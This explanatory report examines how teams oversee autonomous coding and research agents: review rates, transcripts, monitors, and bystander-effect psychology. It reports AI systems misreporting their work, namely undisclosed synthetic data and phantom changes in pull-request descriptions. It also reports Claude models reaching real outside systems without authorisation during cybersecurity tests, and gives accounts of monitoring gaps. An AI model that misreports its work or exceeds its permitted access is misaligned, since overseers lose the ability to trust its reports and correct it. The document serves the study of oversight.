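# Diffusion of responsibility when teams supervise autonomous coding and research agents

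## How teams supervise coding and research agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and changing files, without a person directing each step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and repair software this way. Research agents run experiments and write up the results. The people who set agents to work remain answerable for the output. In a team, several people could check any given piece of agent work, but no one person clearly has to. This tends to lead to what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible for acting because others could act too.

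Using agents as a team is fairly new. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes earlier use of AI as "single-player", with one person using one agent, and the newer pattern as groups of people and agents working in the same space towards shared goals. The obvious person to check an answer used to be whoever typed the request, but there is no obvious person when the agent works for a whole team.

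### From request to result

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found that developers oversaw agents at four stages: setting limits before the run, drafting a plan with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing the result. Watching live was rare, as most participants never set out to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at the logs mostly just glanced at them.

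*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run. Codex's task was to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts loose data into typed objects, so that a record with some bad fields would keep its good ones and report errors for the rest. The agent worked in rounds, writing messages about what it was going to do, issuing commands (searches, edits, tests) and receiving the output. It finished with a message summarizing the change and the testing. The transcript, which researchers often call a trajectory, is the full record of the instructions, visible reasoning, commands, results and final report.

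During such a run, the agent may pause at an approval prompt to ask a person to allow an action. Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The prompt lets a person stop an action before it happens but shows little of what led up to it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a later code review would miss these actions. In their survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code often approved at least one type of action without close review.

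Many teams now approve fewer of their agents' actions in advance. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and in August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on several of its plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Supervision therefore depends more on what people read afterwards.

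When a coding agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the shared code. The reviewer sees the change and the agent's description of it. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer does not see what the agent inspected, which alternatives failed, or what evidence supports its statement that the tests passed. The description can also be wrong. In a set of 23,247 agent-written pull requests cited in the paper, the most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", where the description includes work that is not in the code.

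The cattrs run illustrates what a reviewer can miss without the transcript. Developers who use the library can register a hook, which is their own function for the library to call when it builds a certain type of object. At step 8 the agent wrote, incorrectly, that its new code would still call these hooks. Someone who sees only the changed lines has no particular reason to think about hooks. A second AI agent, which reviewed the change with the transcript, noticed the message, registered a hook that always returns 999, and got back 1. The message was useful even though it was false, because it contained an assumption that a reviewer could test.

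Even so, a raw transcript is a poor guide for a busy reviewer. It can hold stale conclusions, dead ends and secrets, and *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) argues that attaching it to a pull request would only move the bottleneck from reading code to reading transcripts. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, AI reviewers recovered 25.87% of a reference list of review comments with the full transcript and 23.03% without it, and in two of the six set-ups the transcript brought no improvement. Selecting parts of the transcript, or changing when the reviewer consulted it, worked better. Estes and colleagues examined eleven questions that reviewers ask and judged that a transcript fully answers only the question of which agent and model did the work. They found that it answers most of the others in part, so the reviewer still has to interpret the evidence.

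Research agents produce a report or paper instead of a pull request, and this output shows, if anything, even less of how the work was done. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that go from hypothesis through experiments to a written paper. Both occasionally generated synthetic data, or used only a sample of the data provided, without disclosing it in the paper. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers detected methodological flaws with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code.

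Since people cannot read every transcript, some organisations use a monitor, an automated system (often another AI model) that flags suspicious transcripts for a person to check. Security teams call a flag an alert, and hospitals call it an alarm. A false alarm is a flag raised when nothing needed attention, and a monitor's precision is the share of its flags that point to a real problem. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and these went to safety and security staff for review. A monitor greatly reduces how much people have to read, but a team that reads only flagged transcripts has little chance of learning what the monitor misses.

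Triage means sorting items by risk or urgency to decide which ones people read and in what order. The chosen items may go into a shared queue, which any team member may review but no particular person must, or each may go to a named reviewer, who must review it. A name in the records is weaker evidence of who approved a pull request than it used to be, because agents may act through people's own accounts. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, examines this problem.

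### Volume and oversight saturation

Code review developed when people wrote the code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but more lines still mean more work for reviewers. Outside the AI companies, the share of code written by agents is smaller but rising fast. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests across a million open-source repositories in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code.

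In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe oversight saturation, in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, and each added agent adds to the work of overseeing them. Their framework sorts deployments by how much common authority governs the agents: one organisation that governs them all, several organisations under agreed rules, or the open internet with no central authority. Saturation occurs even in the first setting, which is the easiest to oversee. Reviewers start to trust the output too much and stop maintaining their own understanding, a tendency known as automation bias. Repeated requests for approval wear down their judgement until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over time they may lose the knowledge that the job requires.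 These problems can be well advanced before a failure gets through, so a clean record is poor evidence that the reviewing works.

The framework distinguishes saturation from "oversight illegibility", where the reviewer may have enough time but the reasoning is scattered across several agents' logs. Better records might fix that problem, but more reviewing time would not. To prevent saturation, Reid and colleagues propose limiting each reviewer's workload in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. The organisation would track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. They also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent or roll back its actions, because a reviewer who can only approve provides little oversight. The report summarises existing research and practice and does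 not measure how common saturation is.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. Reviewers can miss defects even when they have no backlog. In a controlled study the paper also cites, 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks, but a test aimed at the likely fault would have been more informative.

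Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They say that users must judge the safety of each step while also wanting the task finished, and that plans, commands and outputs arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Long use of automation, they add, erodes the skills needed for that review. This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from research on older kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts. The survey evidence is more mixed. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

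When the load exceeds a reviewer's limit, Reid and colleagues propose that the organisation slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Their account of saturation covers only mechanisms that affect a single overloaded reviewer, but adding a second introduces failures that a lone reviewer cannot have.

### Four failures that look alike

Missed problems look much the same whatever their cause, because in each case somebody could have read the transcript but the problem got through. Teams still need to distinguish the causes, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

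Diffusion of responsibility can leave a problem unhandled because each person who could handle it expects someone else to. For example, a monitor might flag a run in which an agent copied a password into a public log and send the flag to a shared queue. Six engineers see the flag, but each assumes that one of the others will open it, so nobody does. Research on the bystander effect has found that people are less likely to act, or act more slowly, when others are present or assigned to the same task.

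Social loafing means working less hard on a joint task than on the same task alone. A reviewer who does this still opens the item but reads it less carefully. Suppose two engineers must approve an agent's pull request. The first skims it because a colleague will look later, and the colleague skims it because the first has approved it, so the pull request gets two approvals without one proper reading. People can rely on a machine's check in a similar way. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is closer to automation bias, but in practice the reader is still counting on a check made elsewhere.

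Even an engineer working alone can suffer from alert fatigue, which means responding more slowly, less often or less carefully after many alerts, most of them false alarms. For example, an engineer might get forty flags in a week about agents deleting their own temporary files. The forty-first is about an agent that deleted a customer's records, but the engineer closes it after reading only the title.

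Habituation is a fall in scrutiny as a reviewer meets many similar items that turn out fine. It can happen without false alarms. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which it replaced one ordinary approval prompt with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits habituation, but the low blocking rates may not carry over to real projects, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

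More than one of the four can apply to a single item. A flag may go unreviewed because six people share the queue and because all six have learned that flags are usually wrong. Naming one reviewer would make clear who is responsible for the flag, but it would not improve the monitor's precision.

### An example team

The team and numbers in this example are invented. Six engineers share responsibility for a group of coding and research agents, and a monitor scans every transcript the agents produce.

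| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Engineers on the team | 6 |
| Transcripts per day | 300 |
| Transcripts per day with a serious problem | 3 |
| Share of the problem transcripts that the monitor flags | 90% |
| Share of the other transcripts that the monitor flags | 10% |
| Time to read one flagged transcript properly | 10 minutes |

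## Who actually reads what agents do

The example team's agents produce 300 transcripts a day. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, and six engineers working eight-hour days have only 48 hours between them, so some transcripts would go unread even if the engineers did nothing else. It is harder to say how much real teams leave unread, because reading a transcript leaves no public trace. Anyone can see who commented on a public project's pull request on GitHub, so the large studies count reviews of finished code. Evidence about transcripts comes from interviews, fieldwork in one laboratory and whatever AI companies choose to publish.

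### Recorded reviews on GitHub

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, people and agents both reviewed 31%, and people alone reviewed 10%. Overall, about 16% of the agent-written pull requests had a recorded review involving a person.

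Some of the repositories had both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the dataset. In these "shared" repositories, the agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get a review, so the earlier numbers are weaker evidence that people neglect agents' work than they seem. The table gives each outcome as a share of all pull requests in its column. The figures for the other repositories come from subtracting the shared ones from the total.

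| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, other repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 23,980 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 74.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 22.7% | 15.4% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and agents | 12.0% | 7.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

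The comparison reverses because the 61% averages two very different groups of projects. In projects where the dataset had no human-written pull requests, 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. That group is about two and a half times as large as the other, so it dominates the average. The human-written pull requests all come from the shared repositories, where review is much more common, so setting 61% against 35% mostly compares one kind of project with another. Within the shared repositories, 29% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's had no recorded review, a small difference in the opposite direction.

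Duma and colleagues do not establish why so few pull requests are reviewed in the other repositories. Many of these repositories may each have a single developer who directs an agent, merges the results and has no colleague to ask for a review. Diffusion of responsibility needs a group, so it would not explain the missing reviews there. The shared repositories are probably a better guide to teams. In those, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. On this evidence, teams review agents' work about as often as they review each other's, and no person comments on about seven in ten pull requests of either kind.

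People did write different comments on agent-written and human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with text-matching rules, which agreed with manual labels on 96.5% of the 800 comments they checked. In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A developer might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully, or after only seeing that an automated test had failed.

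Most of the remaining comments fell into a category called "human review", which included detailed criticism of the code but also "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), thanks and reminders to merge. The researchers tried to separate substantive comments from procedural ones but gave up because the boundary kept shifting, so some of the recorded human reviews may have involved no real reading. The study also counted a pull request with no comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read it and silently approved it. Nobody knows whether it overcounted or undercounted reviews overall. The study did not control for the size or complexity of the changes, and it has no data on whether anyone opened a transcript.

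### The developer who started the agent

Review practices may also have changed since Duma and colleagues' data, which come from a collection first described in 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), also a study of finished code, used the full pull request histories of a set of public repositories to follow merged pull requests over time. In mid-2025, over 50% of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues think developers were at first willing to merge agents' output unchecked and then came to review it much as they review people's.

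Although agents' and people's code goes unreviewed at the same 14% rate, the agents' unreviewed code has less oversight. Someone who writes code by hand knows roughly what is in it, so one person understands the change even if nobody else looks at it. If nobody looks at an agent's pull request before it is merged, there may be nobody who understands it.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. The researchers point out that how to interpret this depends on whether the developer counts as the author of the agent's code or as an independent reviewer.

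Of 1,000 agent-written pull requests, 401 had no examiner except the developer who started the run, and of 1,000 human-written ones, 215 had no outside examiner. Which group looks better checked depends on who counts as the author of the agent-written code. If the developer is the author, at most 599 of the agent-written pull requests could have had an independent review, compared with up to 785 of the human-written ones, so agents' work looks less well checked. If the agent is the author and the developer is the reviewer, all 401 count as independently reviewed. The 215 still don't, because people can't independently review code they typed themselves. Agents' work then looks better checked, even though the amount of code people read hasn't changed.

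How well a developer can review work they assigned to an agent seems to depend on the kind of mistake. The developer did not write the code, so they are a reasonable second reader for it and may well notice a faulty line. But they also chose the task, worded the instructions, perhaps approved a plan, and want the work finished. If the instructions rested on a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted, the developer will probably bring that misunderstanding to the review, whereas a colleague might question it.

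Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests were merged several times faster than human-written ones and drew less discussion, even per line changed. This could be because reviewers read them less closely or because developers give agents easier work. They also note a conflict with another study, which found that individual reviewers grew less critical of agents' work over time. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get a reader but each reader looks less closely.

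Their own data could support opposite conclusions, so the researchers turned to developers' accounts of what was happening. They collected 38,709 public documents about code review, mostly Reddit threads with some blog posts and articles, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. They then drew a random sample of 3,100 from the recent documents that remained. Three AI coders labelled the claims in the sample and tied each label to a verbatim quotation. One had neutral instructions, one looked for ways agents might weaken review, and one looked for ways they might strengthen it. Working by hand, the researchers used the labels to build a causal theory with 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 relationships between them, three of which are contested.

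The theory's main claim is that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The evidence is public writing, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge over-represents vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell. They offer the theory as a set of hypotheses to test. Duma and colleagues' figures fit it rather well, though. Within the shared repositories, the no-review rate differed by about 6 percentage points between code written by agents and code written by people. Between the two groups of repositories, the rate for agents' code differed by about 45 points.

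### What developers say they read

Repository data cannot show whether anyone looked at an agent's logs or reasoning, so researchers have to ask developers. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers in July and August 2025, when, by Agarwal and colleagues' count, over half of merged agent-written pull requests still got no human review. As noted earlier, the interviewed developers rarely watched agents work. The interviews also show what they read instead of the full record after a run finished.

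Several participants relied on the plan they had put effort into drafting with the agent. They treated a good plan as evidence of good work, assuming the agent had followed it. One participant looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between: "I don't go through it line by line." Others skimmed function names or the agent's own summary. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. Such a diagram can make a big change much easier to understand, but the reader is checking the agent's work against the agent's own description of it.

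Reading every line is not always enough either. One developer who shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, had read all of the code and said the lines "looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. Matching answers are some evidence of correctness, but two agents can make the same mistake, particularly if the prompt caused it.

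At the other extreme, one participant said of serious projects, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer explained that other people in meetings had to make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. A different participant was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter. Two people are limited evidence, but it is plausible that developers read more when they expect a colleague to ask them about the code.

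The participants had practical reasons for reading less. Code they had not written took longer to understand, and there was a lot of it. When they asked the agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to review the whole change again, because the agent might have altered something elsewhere. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare partly because participants broke their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. That explanation applies less to longer tasks.

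Responsibility for an agent can be divided between teams before any review starts. In one interview reported by Dhanorkar and colleagues, the participant used an agent that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model as well. That team would not see the agent's pull requests, and the participant, who did see them, had little idea how the agent was configured. Each side could easily assume the other was watching for problems, though the paper does not report that anything went wrong.

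The participants described their own habits, and nobody measured how long they looked at anything. People may overstate their own diligence, so the claims of thoroughness deserve more doubt than the admissions of skimming.

### Why a research agent's report is not enough

The closest thing to direct observation of people reading transcripts comes from Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, described in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. (Passi is also one of the researchers behind the developer interviews, so the two sources are not fully independent.) The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks to see whether the agents do them in a way that scientists would accept. The team lets the agents run without watching them, then examines the outputs and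 logs.

In one task, the agent had data on the movements of fruit flies while a small light switched on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with the light off, then average those values across the group. The output file was tidy and its numbers fell within the permitted margin, so the team at first believed the agent had succeeded. When they checked its method, they found that it had used one fly with a lot of data to represent all of them. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The numbers were within the margin because that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

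Suppose that three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second when a light comes on. The average is 5, and someone who measured only the middle fly would also get 5. But they wouldn't know how much the flies differ, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with another batch. Reading the final number carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because the number is correct.

A reader who knows the subject may not need the whole log. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first plotted the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong at an early stage. The check takes seconds, but only somebody who knows how flies walk would think of it. It can also miss errors that leave the plot looking plausible. For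 example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run without errors.

Without this kind of shortcut, the reading soon gets out of proportion to the task. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to answer a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

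Passi and Singh think that people can intervene in an agent's work only if they know enough about the system, see enough of what it does and have enough control over it. In their experience, companies that build agents put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping users understand what has happened, and a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They want organisations to assign oversight duties only to people who are also given the time, training, authority and expertise to carry them out, because otherwise the person in charge mainly serves to take the blame.

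The laboratory is unusual because finding agents' mistakes is the project's whole purpose. Scientists who wanted the fly speeds for a paper would have had much less reason to open the log once they had a sensible number. The fieldwork is good evidence of what people can catch by reading logs, but it provides little evidence of how often they read them.

In the fly example, the reported result was accurate, and the laboratory had a reference answer to check it against. Someone who gives a research agent an open question usually has no reference answer. If the agent has used synthetic data without saying so, as the systems tested by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah occasionally did, a manager who reads only the report may think the findings are stronger than they are.

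### One researcher and dozens of agents

Some projects produce too much output for anyone to read in full. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Martin et al. (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, add that the work took dozens of agents, one researcher to direct them and roughly 6 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word).

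Thirteen million lines in 11 days is an average of nearly 14 lines per second. The researcher could have read only a small fraction of them, but didn't need to read more to trust the proof, because Lean checks the steps. Lean can't check whether the final theorem is the one people meant to prove, so a person still needs to read its statement and the definitions it depends on. Fermat's statement is short, so that part of the reading is manageable.

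The researcher also had help directing the work, which is a different job from verifying the result. The agents coordinated through a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller statements the agents had split it into. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. A graph like this lets a person see, without opening any proofs, which parts remain unproved and where work has stalled.

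Anthropic later repeated the exercise with one agent leading 999 helpers and no researcher steering them. Starting with some of the definitions and lemmas from the first project, they finished in 28.7 hours with about a third as many tokens, which is still around 19,000 tokens per second. Automated systems supervised the agents. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with no internet access.

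Mathematics is a favourable case because software can check whether a proof is correct. Most coding and research work has no check as strict as Lean, and passing tests is a much weaker guarantee. Even with Lean, a valid proof doesn't show what the agents did to produce it. An agent could write a valid lemma and also try to open files outside its task, which is presumably why Anthropic added the classifier and the monitor even though it could already check the proof.

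### Inside AI companies

AI companies use agents for much of their own work, including safety research and the training of new models. Automated monitors usually scan the transcripts of this work first, and people see only some of what the monitors flag. A human reviewer then judges whether the flagged behaviour is a concern and decides what to do. Much of this monitoring and review happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats such monitoring separately from pull request reviews, which it lists among the measures that can block a harmful action. This distinction is useful for any team, since a person who approves the code may never see the transcript.

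During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, explains how the company looked for such cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January.

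The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At ten minutes per transcript, reading the 9.2 million would have taken people more than 750 years of full-time work, so there was no realistic alternative to machine reading. But the monitor can only review the transcripts it is given. Preparing transcripts for an outside organisation exposed the gap in the first search, and by then the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

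Companies have published much less about the human stage. In 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, examined what outsiders could learn about this kind of monitoring and knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything on it. Both test their monitors with synthetic transcripts written to contain harmful acts that a monitor should catch. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how many passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is reassuring only if the employees were noticing more than the obvious cases.

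GovAI recommends that companies publish what share of their agents' output they monitor, what share of test transcripts reach a person, and what share of those the person escalates. It also asks them to report the time between an attack and its detection. The escalation rate is the figure most directly relevant to whether human reviewers are doing their part.

This figure could matter a lot for the example team. Its monitor flags 90% of the transcripts with a serious problem. Suppose the engineers open two thirds of these flags and recognise the problem in three quarters of those they open. They would then escalate half of the flagged problems, and the team would catch 45% of its serious problems overall. An outsider who knew only the 90% figure would think the team catches twice as many serious problems as it does.

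Even the escalation rate doesn't show whether engineers never opened a flag or opened it and missed the problem. Both lower the rate by the same amount, although the first might come from diffusion of responsibility and the second from careless reading. To tell these apart, a company would need to record how many flags anyone opened. It would also need test transcripts that resemble real problems, as GovAI notes, and preferably reviewers who can't tell which transcripts are tests.

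In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR gave an outside opinion on Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They therefore assessed a description of the monitoring and did not read the transcripts themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

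Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

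## Why people act less when responsibility is shared

Companies publish very little about how many of the flags raised by their monitors are ever opened, so the best evidence on how people act when several could respond to the same problem comes from outside software. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly with staged emergencies. Clinics that send the same test result to two doctors are more like a team sharing a queue of flags.

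### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) started from newspaper reports that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. They suspected that each witness held back partly because there were other witnesses, while commentators at the time took the reports as proof of urban apathy. Later researchers have questioned the newspaper account.

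In their experiment, each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. An assistant sat at the end of the corridor, and the researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room, ending the trial after six minutes if the student hadn't left. They varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

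| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Responded before the victim's voice cut off | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The voice cut off after about two minutes. Within six minutes, every student who expected no other help had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others could hear it. Each group had only 13 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

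The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still hesitating when the time ran out. Afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had known that others were listening but that this had not affected what they did, although on average it clearly had. If a manager asked engineers whether sharing a queue makes them less likely to open a flag, they might sincerely say no and be wrong.

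### Three explanations and a silent queue

Latané and Darley later proposed that a bystander has to get through several steps before helping. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, the person must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that they are responsible for acting. Similarly, before acting on a flag, an engineer has to see it, think it might be a real problem and think it is theirs to deal with.

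Diffusion of responsibility affects how people decide whose job it is to act. When several people witness an emergency, they share both the duty to act and the blame for doing nothing. Witnesses who can't see each other may also assume that somebody has already started helping. All of this can happen in an online queue where engineers don't communicate, because each engineer only needs to know that colleagues have the same flag. Showing who has opened each flag would correct the belief that somebody is already dealing with it, but would not stop an engineer from expecting that somebody soon will.

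People can also take an emergency less seriously when others around them seem calm. In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who kept writing. This effect can't explain the seizure results, because those students couldn't see anyone else's reaction. It also wouldn't occur in a queue that showed nothing about how colleagues had reacted. But many work tools show who has viewed an item, and a flag that five colleagues have viewed without comment looks harmless, even if each of them only read the title.

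A third explanation is fear of embarrassment. Darley and Latané thought some of their students were afraid of looking foolish by overreacting. Embarrassment probably has little effect on whether an engineer opens a flag, because opening one is private. It could matter a lot once the engineer has read the transcript and has to decide whether to stop a colleague's agent over something that may be fine.

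### Where the effect is weaker

Decades of further experiments have supported the bystander effect, though its size varies with the situation. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 independent results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The reduction was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the risk of stepping in was physical. Their explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and become agitated enough to act.

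An earlier experiment by Fischer and three colleagues found that the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with another person. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

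This finding would be reassuring if engineers could easily tell which flags were dangerous, since those are the ones a team most wants them to act on. The participants could see how dangerous the man was before they decided what to do, but an engineer usually has to open a transcript to find out how serious a flag is. A flag that reads "possible credential exposure" might be about a dummy password in a test file or the key to a customer database, and the two look the same until somebody checks. Unless the monitor can indicate severity reliably, engineers will therefore probably respond to flags more as the participants responded to the skinny man than to the brute.

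The meta-analysis also found that the effect was smaller when the bystanders were not strangers, which should help teams of engineers who know each other. The effect was larger when the other bystanders were present only virtually, as colleagues in an online queue are.

### The chance that anyone acts

A person in trouble often needs help from only one bystander, and a larger group has more people who might help. If each of n people independently acts with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

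Darley and Latané applied this formula to their own results. By the time the victim's voice cut off, a single listener had an 85% chance of having responded. With two listeners, each had a 62% chance, which would have given the victim an 86% chance of help. With five, each had a 31% chance, which would have given him an 84% chance. The fall in each listener's willingness to act almost exactly cancelled the advantage of having more listeners.

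The victim would still have waited longer in the larger group. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, while the chance that anyone in a group of five had done so was zero. If an agent has copied a password into a public log, a similar delay could do the harm, even if somebody eventually opens the flag.

Outside the laboratory, somebody usually helps. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1. Starting from the average odds of 10 to 1, one more bystander would raise them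 to 11 to 1, increasing the chance of help from 90.9% to 91.7%.

These results are consistent with the bystander effect found in laboratory experiments. On average, 16 bystanders were present and about four intervened, so most did nothing. The footage can't show how the same people would have behaved alone.

It is also uncertain how far the street results apply to a team of engineers. Bystanders at a fight can see that nobody has dealt with it yet, and they can join in once somebody else has made the first move. An unopened flag, however, sinks down the list as newer ones arrive, and a team of six has far fewer potential helpers than a busy street.

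### The volunteer's dilemma

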